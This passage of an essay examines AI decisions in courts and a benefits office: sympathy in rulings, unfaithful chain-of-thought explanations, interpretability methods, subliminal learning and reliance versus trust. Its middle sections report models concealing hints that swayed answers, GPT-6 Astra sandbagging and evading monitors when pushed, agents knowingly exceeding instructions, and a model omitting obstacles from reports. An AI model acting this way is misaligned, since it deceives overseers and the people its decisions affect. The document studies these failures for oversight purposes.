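Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with GPT-5 and 61 federal judges. In the new case, a passenger was hurt in a road accident after a friend offered a lift. They varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the law was a fixed rule or a looser standard. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time. The judges were inconsistent in such choice-of-law cases, where a court must decide which place's law applies, and Posner said in his lecture that they sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

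A different experiment suggests that newer models do react to a defendant's plea, though often by becoming harsher. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented American criminal cases. Each model took the part of 12 jurors with different political views, and decided cases with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. A legal expert had graded the possible verdicts for severity from 0, for not guilty, to 15. These are four of the models:

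| Model | Verdict milder after the statement | Verdict harsher | No change | Average change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 5% | 80% | −0.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 82% | +0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 14% | 78% | +0.39 |
| Qwen3 | 11% | 19% | 70% | +0.59 |

Most of each model's verdicts stayed the same after the statement. The average verdict became harsher for 15 of the 20 models and milder for five, mostly by a small fraction of a point. Wu notes that human jurors also tend to make up their minds early and can take an emotional appeal as a sign of guilt.

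However, the statements contained evidence as well as appeals for sympathy. In Wu's example, a woman's fingerprints are on the kitchen knife that killed her partner. She tells the jury that he had threatened her for weeks, that he came at her with a bottle, and that she reacted. A juror may pity her more after hearing this, but has also heard her admit to killing him. Unlike the war crimes experiment, Wu's can't separate the response to her distress from the response to her admission.

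The simulated jurors were also more lenient towards defendants from backgrounds like their own, and harsher towards those from opposite backgrounds. Inzlicht and colleagues had praised ChatGPT for being free of this bias. Wu's models may have shown it because they were asked to play particular people. A developer who tries to make a model more compassionate by having it imitate human decision-makers may therefore get their favouritism as well.

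### Is ignoring sympathy a fault?

Posner and Saran lean towards calling it a fault. They reason that experienced judges are generally better at judging than students, so a machine that rules like a student probably lacks something that experience teaches, such as knowing when strict precedent would produce an unjust result. Posner asked in his lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes a Post columnist who thought the judges' sensitivity might be fallibility or wisdom, and perhaps both.

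The argument from experience is not very strong. Judges could be better than students overall and still have picked up some bad habits, and the experiment doesn't show that the rulings they reached through sympathy were more just. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites other research finding that more attractive defendants have received less severe outcomes, that judges have favoured members of their own ethnic group, and that officials deciding asylum claims were less likely to approve a claim after approving the previous one.

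Much depends on what prompts the sympathy. In the war crimes appeal, the researchers chose a portrait of the defendant that had no legal bearing on the outcome. Ignoring it seems right, just as it would be right to ignore an applicant's good looks. The hospital stay is relevant because it explains why the form was late, and the hungry man's situation is relevant if the office allows its staff to consider hardship. GPT-4o disregarded an irrelevant portrait, but we can't infer from that how it would treat either of these cases.

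The failed prompts are more worrying, because GPT-4o gave sympathy no weight even when the researchers told it to consider sympathy. If a benefits office had authorised leniency in cases of hardship and its software behaved the same way, applicants would never receive that leniency. The software would mention the man's hunger and then refuse him, and the failure would be hard to notice because the letter would show that the system had taken in every fact. Whether newer models would use such discretion properly is a separate question from whether they follow the law when they have none.

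Before relying on a machine, an office could test whether it carries compassion into its decisions by giving it pairs of late applications. Some pairs would differ only in how badly the applicant needs the money, and others only in how movingly the applicant writes. If the office's policy allows leniency for hardship, the difference in need should sometimes change the decision, but the difference in writing should not.

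Such a test would work less well for the man who forgot. Two decent caseworkers with the same discretion could disagree about him without either being mistaken, because he has no right to what he is asking for. Posner said of close cases in court that he wanted "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". Whether or not a caseworker lets the man off, she can at least explain her decision to him and to the people who applied on time.

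## Can a machine's reasoning be put into human terms?

A language model can also explain why an application was refused, and its letter will probably be clearer than a caseworker's. But the explanation helps the applicant only if it describes what led to the decision. Otherwise, she may use her appeal to contest a reason that played no part in it.

### Secrecy, expertise and mismatch

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. The owner may keep the system secret. The people it affects may lack the technical skill to read it. Or the methods and scale of machine learning may produce something people can't follow.

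Suppose the woman who was in hospital asks how the office's model decided to refuse her. If the supplier keeps the model secret, a court can order it to disclose the model, and an expert can read it for her if she can't. But the expert may be left with Leslie's "glass box", in which every calculation is visible but none amounts to a reason for the refusal. A caseworker considers the file using a few ideas, such as illness and lateness, but nothing in training required the model's numbers to match those ideas.

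Courts and experts are familiar remedies, but researchers have had to invent new ones for the mismatch between a machine's computation and human ideas. These new remedies work better in some cases than in others.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. The model worked along two paths at the same time, whereas children learn to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

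The model uses two paths to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives "near 92". The other uses only the last digits. The model has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, much as people memorise their addition tables. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so combining the two paths gives the correct answer.

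The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation as well, and found the same two paths.

The model wasn't necessarily lying. Lindsey and colleagues point out that it learned to add and to explain addition through different processes. Training shaped the two paths it uses to add because they produced correct sums, but the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, in which people describe carrying.

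In this case, the mismatch with human ideas was small, since a few ordinary sentences can describe both paths. However, the model's own description of its computation was different from this one.

A false explanation of how a model did a sum does little harm, because anyone can check that the answer is 95. A decision about a late application is harder to check, so people depend more on the reason given. Suppose the model rejects the application from the woman in hospital, and its stated reason is that somebody at her home could have posted the form. She sends proof that she lives alone. If that was the real reason, the decision should change. But if the model rejected her because her letter was short, her proof has no bearing on the real reason, and the model may reject her again with a new reason that sounds just as sensible.

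The manager would be misled as well. After reading a hundred such letters, he might conclude that the model cares about whether applicants have help at home, and then predict its next decisions wrongly. Language models learn from writing that contains plenty of good moral explanations, so a well-argued letter is weak evidence of how the model decided.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it gives the considerations that produced the decision. "I carried the 1" is plausible but unfaithful. In the example above, "I refused her because her letter was short" would be faithful, though no office would want to give that reason.

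To find out whether an explanation is faithful, somebody has to change one thing and see whether the decision changes as the explanation implies, because reading the explanation more carefully mostly tests whether it is plausible. The applicant runs such a test by accident when she provides proof that she lives alone. Researchers run these tests deliberately by altering the question, the model's written reasoning, or the numbers inside the model.

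### Planted hints

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions from two standard academic tests and planted hints about the answer. The six kinds of hint included flattery of the user's opinion, visual patterns, data attached to the question, and ways to exploit the grader. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it.

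The hint appeared in 25 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought and 39 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's. The rest argued for the answer with no sign of what had prompted it. These unfaithful chains of thought were also longer than the faithful ones, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more faithful. In a benefits office, the hint might be a caseworker's note saying "probably a refusal". The model could follow the note, then justify the refusal with a page about the regulations that leaves the note out.

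Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training and family predicted this rate better than its size did, which suggests that developers can influence the rate. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the rates are less precise than they look.

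Young also searched the models' reasoning and final answers separately for keywords, and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. Alternatively, the answers may omit the hint because they are summaries and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, an applicant who gets only the final letter is much less likely to learn about the caseworker's note than an inspector who can read the reasoning.

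Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on the kind of hint. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, given 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Chen and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Planted hints are artificial, but models can also reason unfaithfully without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning in responses to ordinary test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. If it answers yes both to "Is this river longer than that one?" and to the reverse, at least one of its arguments can't be what determined its answer. Models trained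 to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

### Changing the written reasoning

If a chain of thought produces the answer, damaging it should affect the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers stopped the reasoning early or inserted errors. Models could still reach the correct answer, which suggests that they did not always rely on the written reasoning.

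This evidence is inconclusive, because a model that recovers from an inserted error may have detected it, as a careful person would. The same paper cites Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another and don't reveal how the model works inside.

Writing out its reasoning can also help a model solve a problem. A model can do only a limited number of calculation steps before it must produce the next token, and writing down intermediate results lets it use them later. In hard tasks, an inspector may therefore see steps that the model needed. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can be very informative to a monitor without mirroring the whole internal process. For example, after agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators learned from their chains of thought that some of the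 agents knew they were exceeding their instructions.

### GPT-6 Astra becomes harder to monitor

That kind of evidence may be getting scarcer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model's *monitorability* is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitorability is OpenAI's term for the extent to which a chain of thought contains incriminating information about a model's misbehaviour. This is a lower standard than faithfulness, because a monitor needs only enough information to catch the misbehaviour.

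Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. It could also sometimes get past the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence that it was hiding messages inside ordinary text, and inferred that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

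OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. But the blog post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the system card as saying that the company's standard monitorability evaluations show decreases too. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial". A model that misbehaves less often could still leave the office worse off if nobody can find the remaining cases.

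The model's design has caused a separate worry. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, in which a model passes its numbers through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told the magazine they feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Their concern was not that the loops had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Gizmodo notes that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring chains of thought valuable but "fragile".

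### Finding concepts inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's computation directly instead of relying on what the model writes. A model processes text through a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. A single artificial neuron usually responds to several unrelated concepts, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. As a result, researchers mostly can't explain the computation by finding out what each neuron responds to.

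*Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper to the addition study, describes a way round this. The researchers train a more readable replacement for part of the model. The replacement approximates the original's calculations using *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a concept that people recognise. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it and looking for what they have in common. They then trace which features strengthen or weaken which others on the way to an answer.

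The replacement only approximates the original model, so the resulting diagram is a hypothesis about how the original works. The researchers test it by changing features inside the original. In one example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The diagram showed Dallas leading to Texas, and Texas together with "capital" leading to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap should not have had this effect if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. However, the researchers found that the model also used a shortcut alongside the two steps.

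The researchers also tested the model's path for adding last digits. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This change is much better evidence of how the model adds than the text it generated about carrying.

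Researchers using this method sometimes find a reason that a professional would accept. Lindsey and colleagues described a patient 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the right ribs. They had the model suggest one other symptom to ask about, and it suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active inside the model, although the description did not contain the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder problems it had also represented. So a doctor's explanation that "it was checking for preeclampsia" would be largely faithful.

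Other cases were less clear. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, a good question, but the researchers couldn't tell from the diagram whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against another. Their successful diagrams capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so an office can't use this method to promise every applicant an explanation.

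### What a model can put into words

The addition example suggests that a model can use information it can't report. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a way to separate what a model can report from what it can't. Their *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, shows which words a model is ready to say at a given stage of processing, whether or not it goes on to say them. It relies on this average:

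J = E[ ∂h_final / ∂h ]

Here h is the list of numbers at some layer, and h_final is the list at the last layer, from which the model picks its next token. The fraction measures how much a small change in each number in h would change each number in h_final. E is the average over many positions in a thousand sample texts. Averaging removes what depends on one particular text and keeps what a pattern generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The researchers multiply the numbers at a layer by J, apply the model's final step, and get a ranked list of words.

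Researchers gave Claude the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the phrase nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unspoken step, a swap produced the new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

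The researchers call the collection of these patterns the J-space. It typically holds about 25 active word patterns at once and accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal numbers. Another experiment shows what the rest can do without it. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read a question:

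| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

The model wrote correct Spanish while the pattern it used to report the language was for French, so the information it needed to continue the passage lay elsewhere. According to Anthropic, a model can speak fluently, recall simple facts and use correct grammar without its J-space. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model mostly failed to reason through an unspoken step. Its arithmetic suffered much less if it wrote out its steps, which supports the view that written reasoning can partly substitute for the J-space.

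If a model has practised the decision on the late application fifty thousand times, that decision might become as automatic as continuing a Spanish sentence. The model could then refuse the form by one route and compose its explanation by another, as it did with the sum. Gurnee and colleagues similarly warn that training might reinforce a bad behaviour until it becomes a fixed circuit that the lens doesn't detect. They consider the lens useful for monitoring but not sufficient.

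The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. Even when the relevant concepts are present, it doesn't show how they are related. If it showed "hospital", "daughter" and "late" for a benefits file, an inspector couldn't tell whether the applicant or her daughter was in hospital, or whether the model treated the stay as the cause of the delay. "She could not have applied in time" relates a person, an illness and a date, and most moral reasons have a similar structure.

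The researchers brought a model's words and conduct closer together by training it to state ethical principles if somebody interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved on uninterrupted tasks, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. After the training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing them undid much of the improvement, but only part of it on a test of deception. A model can therefore use some of the same internal processes to state a principle and to act on it.

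These are mostly a developer's experiments on its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and cautions that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Interpretability researchers usually look for human concepts inside a machine. People can also try to learn the machine's concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself.

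The researchers represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal numbers and looked for the simplest direction that fitted the plans AlphaZero chose. They kept only concepts that held information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. Each concept also had to be teachable, so that another AI system without it could learn it from examples and do better as a result.

Four leading grandmasters then solved chess puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and afterwards solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below follow from the percentages and puzzle totals in the paper:

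| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The four grandmasters together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth improved by one puzzle. The new puzzles may have been easier, and there was no comparison group because all four players studied AlphaZero's calculations. One player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle about valuing space over captured pieces but missed it in a later one, so the researchers concluded that the player had not learned the concept.

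The players' comments are better evidence of understanding than the scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained that the advanced pawn would give White something to attack. This is the best kind of translation from machine reasoning into human terms, because another player can check the explanation on the board.

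This is easier in chess than it would be in benefits work, because the grandmasters already had a rich vocabulary for plans and everyone agrees that the aim is to win. If caseworkers learned to recognise an unfamiliar consideration in a benefits model, they would still have to decide whether it was a good reason to refuse somebody.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Some of what one model passes to another may have no meaning that a person could learn to see. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model, the student, on the teacher's numbers, which didn't mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the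 student sometimes enthusiastically answered cats.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several of OpenAI's models and also showed it in Qwen2.5, an open model from China. Other researchers found it in one of Google's Gemma models. A person reading the data would not have noticed the preference, because they would have seen only sequences of numbers.

The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a retraining method that saves computation by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the originals alone. If that is right, developers may be able to avoid subliminal learning by retraining their models another way. This is hard to check for the OpenAI models because the company doesn't disclose how its retraining service works.

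Until researchers establish the cause, reading training data written by another model is a weak safeguard. A supplier might remove every sentence that showed prejudice against applicants from an older model's output, train a new benefits model on the rest, and still pass the prejudice on.

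## Must a system be understood before it is relied on?

Researchers can explain only part of what a large model does, so an office that insisted on understanding every decision could not use one. But people rely on many things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to steady patients' moods although researchers aren't sure why it helps. They kept using both drugs because patients got better.

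A persuasive theory can also do harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. The explanation was easy to follow, but clinical trials eventually showed it was false. Some writers on medical AI conclude that accuracy should come first, and that preferring a less accurate system because doctors can follow it may be a "lethal prejudice".

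Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. In an earlier version of the paper, they point out that doctors may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate opaque ones, and a hospital gains little from an accurate model that its doctors ignore.

The medical argument also depends on what the trials tested. In *Beyond transparency*, the philosopher Durán (2025) discusses a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate because hospitals usually send these patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survive. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. The comparison with aspirin therefore supports relying on an opaque system only for the task it was tested on.

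### Computational reliabilism

Under Durán's *computational reliabilism*, people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, even if nobody can follow its steps. On the usual view, somebody first has to show how the algorithm produced the output. Durán counts an algorithm as reliable if it would produce true outputs most of the time over a suitable range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet, so a good record so far is not enough.

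Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so people have to infer it from what Durán calls reliability indicators. He gives three types:

| Type of indicator | What it includes | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, careful handling of data, validation against known cases, a history of methods that worked or failed | The system reads dates correctly on forms it has not processed before |
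| Computer-based scientific practice | Expert knowledge, and concepts and theories accepted in the field | People who know about illness and benefits helped define "unable to apply" |
| Social construction of reliability | Debate, testing, replication, acceptance or rejection by the communities concerned | Caseworkers, applicants and outside researchers have challenged its decisions |

Durán argues that technical performance is never enough by itself. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing scores 0.5. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than guessing, which suggests it had originally found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still thinks nobody could justifiably believe someone was a criminal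 on this basis, because what counts as criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection with what researchers know about crime.

He adds that looking inside the network would not have helped much, because it would only have shown which facial features produced the result. But that information seems more useful than he suggests. If a verdict depends on the curve of somebody's mouth, there is good reason to reject it, so an explanation can reveal that a system is bad even when it can't establish that a system is good.

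Durán and Pozzi (2025) raise two further difficulties in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*. A system that diagnoses cancer correctly in most cases is still reliable by definition after it misses one patient's tumour, but it isn't clear that doctors should keep relying on it. People also never have all the relevant indicators, so they may give too much weight to the few they have.

But Durán and Pozzi also find a problem with demanding explanations. Researchers who explain an opaque model with a simpler imitation need a reason to believe the imitation is accurate. If that reason had to come from another model, that model would need checking too, and the checking would never end. At some point, even someone who insists on explanations has to accept a method because it is reliable.

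### Do people meet the standard?

Human decisions are often opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. A caseworker who cites a regulation when she refuses a form may really have been put off by the handwriting. If the office accepts her decisions anyway, rejecting a model that is at least as transparent seems inconsistent.

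Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports a similar explanation from the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. They think people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque judges, recruiters and doctors because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but denies that this settles whether AI must be understood before it is relied on. The hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable, similar from one person to the next, and comparatively safe. A manager knows that caseworkers get tired and may favour people like themselves, and can watch for both. AI systems learn from different data, pursue different goals and change quickly, so they may go wrong in ways nobody is looking for, including new and better-hidden forms of racism.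 Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

Hill's reply succeeds against the simple comparison, but it calls for knowledge of how a system fails, and explanation is only one source of that knowledge. Hill concedes that the difference between people and AI might disappear if there were a single kind of AI that changed slowly and that people had observed for a long time. Current models are replaced too quickly for that. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra within three months and was more likely to leave obstacles out of its reports. A manager who had learned how the first model behaved would have had to start again with the second.

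### The right to an explanation

The woman who was in hospital needs more than accuracy. She may want to correct a mistake, avoid another refusal next year, or complain about the rule. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a moral right to explanations for this reason, whatever the law provides. She bases the right on "informed self-advocacy", the ability to present one's interests and values to decision-makers and to adjust one's behaviour to their rules. This matters particularly in hierarchical institutions that people can't choose to leave. Stanford HAI's *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020) applies the idea to banks and landlords that use AI. When they give little or no reason for a decision, the people they turn away have no basis for objecting.

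Vredenburgh asks for explanations in terms of rules, both causal and normative. In the benefits office, a causal explanation would be that the form arrived after the deadline and the program rejects late forms whatever the reason. A normative explanation would justify that rule. The causal explanation is easy to give for the one-line program, though the manager may struggle to defend the rule. With a trained model, he may be able to defend what the office was aiming for but not know what led to this particular refusal.

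Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, objects that automated systems may be unable to provide such explanations, and recommends judging them by their outcomes instead. This would help an inspector more than an applicant. If an office decides 980 of 1,000 files correctly, the other 20 applicants need a way to find out that their decisions were wrong, and they can't learn this from the overall rate. The public also has an interest in understanding these systems. In a paper announced in MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it.

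Taylor is right that explanations can have drawbacks. The office may have to use simpler, less accurate rules to give the applicant a true explanation that she can check. Human caseworkers face a similar choice, because the best decision on an unusual file may be one that no existing rule covers.

### Husserl's calculating machine

Ierna (2026) explains in *Ethically Justifying Mechanical Calculation* that the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who died in 1938, at first held that people should ultimately justify their actions from their own insight. Husserl saw that this would forbid anyone from using a table of logarithms or a calculating machine without seriously understanding the theory behind it.

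Husserl accepted that no individual could live like this. Scientists divide the work and trust one another's specialities, so the community can have the insight that each member lacks. Ierna adds that if people are obliged to choose the greater good, they are also obliged to use the tools that help them achieve it. Under the final form of Husserl's demand, a clerk can use a calculator she doesn't understand because somebody else understands it.

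A large model does not fully meet even this weaker demand, because there may be nobody in the community who can explain why it refused a particular form. A reliabilist could reply that the community has another kind of insight, since it knows from tests how often the model makes mistakes.

That reply doesn't address Husserl's other worry, that people who turn ideas into symbols and process them by rule can forget what the symbols were for. An office that has spent years counting the files it settles within five days may come to treat meeting that deadline as its purpose. A more reliable system would not correct the mistake, because the office would judge the system's reliability by the same count.

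### What would a good record of mercy look like?

Computational reliabilism requires some way to tell when an output is true. A doctor who suspects cancer can send tissue to a laboratory to check. But if the office accepts a late form from the man who forgot the deadline and has nothing to eat, people could learn what happened next and still disagree about whether the decision was right, whether he spent the money on food, wasted it or missed the next deadline too.

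Durán calls an output true if it is adequate for the purpose at hand, even if it isn't true in a strict sense. He recognises that concepts such as health vary with people's values. A community that considers blood transfusions harmful, for instance, will regard a member who has had one as unhealthy. But anyone who uses this definition has to say whose purpose the output must serve. On the question of mercy, the people who pay for the benefits and the people who need them may have different purposes.

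Some parts of the decision can be checked against facts. The hospital can confirm when the woman was a patient, and her bank statement can show how long her money will last. An office can record how often a system gets such things right. For the judgment itself, the nearest substitute is to measure how often the system agrees with people, and the office has to decide which people to ask, about which cases, and how much thought they should give each case before answering.

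Even in medicine, it matters whose judgment a system is compared with. Durán describes Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for cancer diagnosis and treatment that sold well in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched local doctors' best diagnoses. Patients' survival could in principle help show which doctors were right. If caseworkers in one town excuse forgetfulness and those in another do not, there is no comparable measure of who is right. The office could compare the system with its senior staff, an appeal panel, applicants or the public, but choosing among them means deciding whose judgment has authority.

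The mix of cases can hide how a system handles the difficult ones. Suppose an office has 1,000 late files. All its caseworkers agree about 900, and on each of the other 100 they split 60 to 40. The office compares two systems with a caseworker picked at random for each file:

| System | Expected agreement on 900 clear files | Expected agreement on 100 disputed files | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin on disputed files | 900 | 50 | 95% |
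| Always sides with the majority | 900 | 60 | 96% |

The overall scores differ by only one point, although the first system decides every disputed file at random. Reporting the disputed files separately would reveal more, but no system could be expected to score above 60 on them because the caseworkers disagree. A low score can mean that the system judges badly or that people disagree.

The record also depends on how much the person reflects. Suppose a caseworker decides the 100 disputed files in one afternoon, and a system agrees with her on every one. She then telephones the applicants, talks to her colleagues and changes 20 of her decisions. The system's agreement with her falls from 100 per cent to 80 per cent, although the system hasn't changed. Her later decisions are probably the better standard if she learned something new, but they may be worse if she gave in to an impatient senior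 colleague. More reflection could change her decisions again, and no fact about the files determines when she has reflected enough.

The office could set conditions in advance, such as requiring caseworkers to hear from the applicant, decide independently before discussing the file, and write down their reasons. These conditions also reflect values, but people who disagree about the hungry man's case may find it easier to agree on the conditions.

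Durán's third type of indicator, which includes public debate, looks promising here. His example is BenevolentAI, a system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists warned that the drug could harm patients with weak immune systems. The researchers largely accepted the concern, and further laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug. Laboratory tests can't settle a debate about mercy, but the debate can still expose decisions that almost nobody would defend after thinking about them, such as refusing someone because her letter was short. A system that makes many such decisions is unreliable by any standard an office would plausibly choose. A track record can therefore rule out a bad system more easily than it can show that a system judges disputed cases well.

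A doctor can often point to a patient's recovery instead of explaining how a treatment works. But when no later result would show whether leniency was right, people have to judge the decision largely by the reasons for it.

### Reliance and trust

Even an excellent record might justify only relying on a system, not trusting it. In an example Giubilini borrows from the philosopher Richard Holton, a climber can take hold of either a rope or a companion's hand, and may think them equally reliable. But if the companion doesn't bother to pull, the climber will feel let down in a way that nobody feels let down by a rope. In an influential 1986 account of this difference, the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting people means relying on their goodwill. Durán and Pozzi describe trust more generally as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility.

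Mark Ryan argues in *In AI We Trust* (2020), which Pedeferri (2021) summarises, that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. He considers three accounts of trust. The affective account requires the trusted party to act out of goodwill, and the normative account requires it to have a commitment to keep. Ryan thinks AI can satisfy neither, because it has no feelings and can't bear moral responsibility. On the rational account, trust is only a prediction from past behaviour. An AI system could satisfy this account, but Ryan regards what it describes as reliance rather than trust.

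He illustrates the difference with a sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears legal penalties. The employer's staff can rely on him, but he is not trustworthy. The example also shows why motives matter even to people who care only about reliability. If the penalties disappeared, the employer's behaviour would probably change, and his past record would not have predicted it. An AI system that behaves well only when it detects a test presents a similar problem, whether or not it has motives in the human sense.

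Durán and Pozzi describe four kinds of reply to arguments like Ryan's:

- Starke and colleagues attribute a weak form of agency to AI. They compare it to a kind of key once used in Berlin, which the user could not remove without locking the door, so that its design helped to make people lock up. It is hard to see how agency this weak could make a system responsible for anything.
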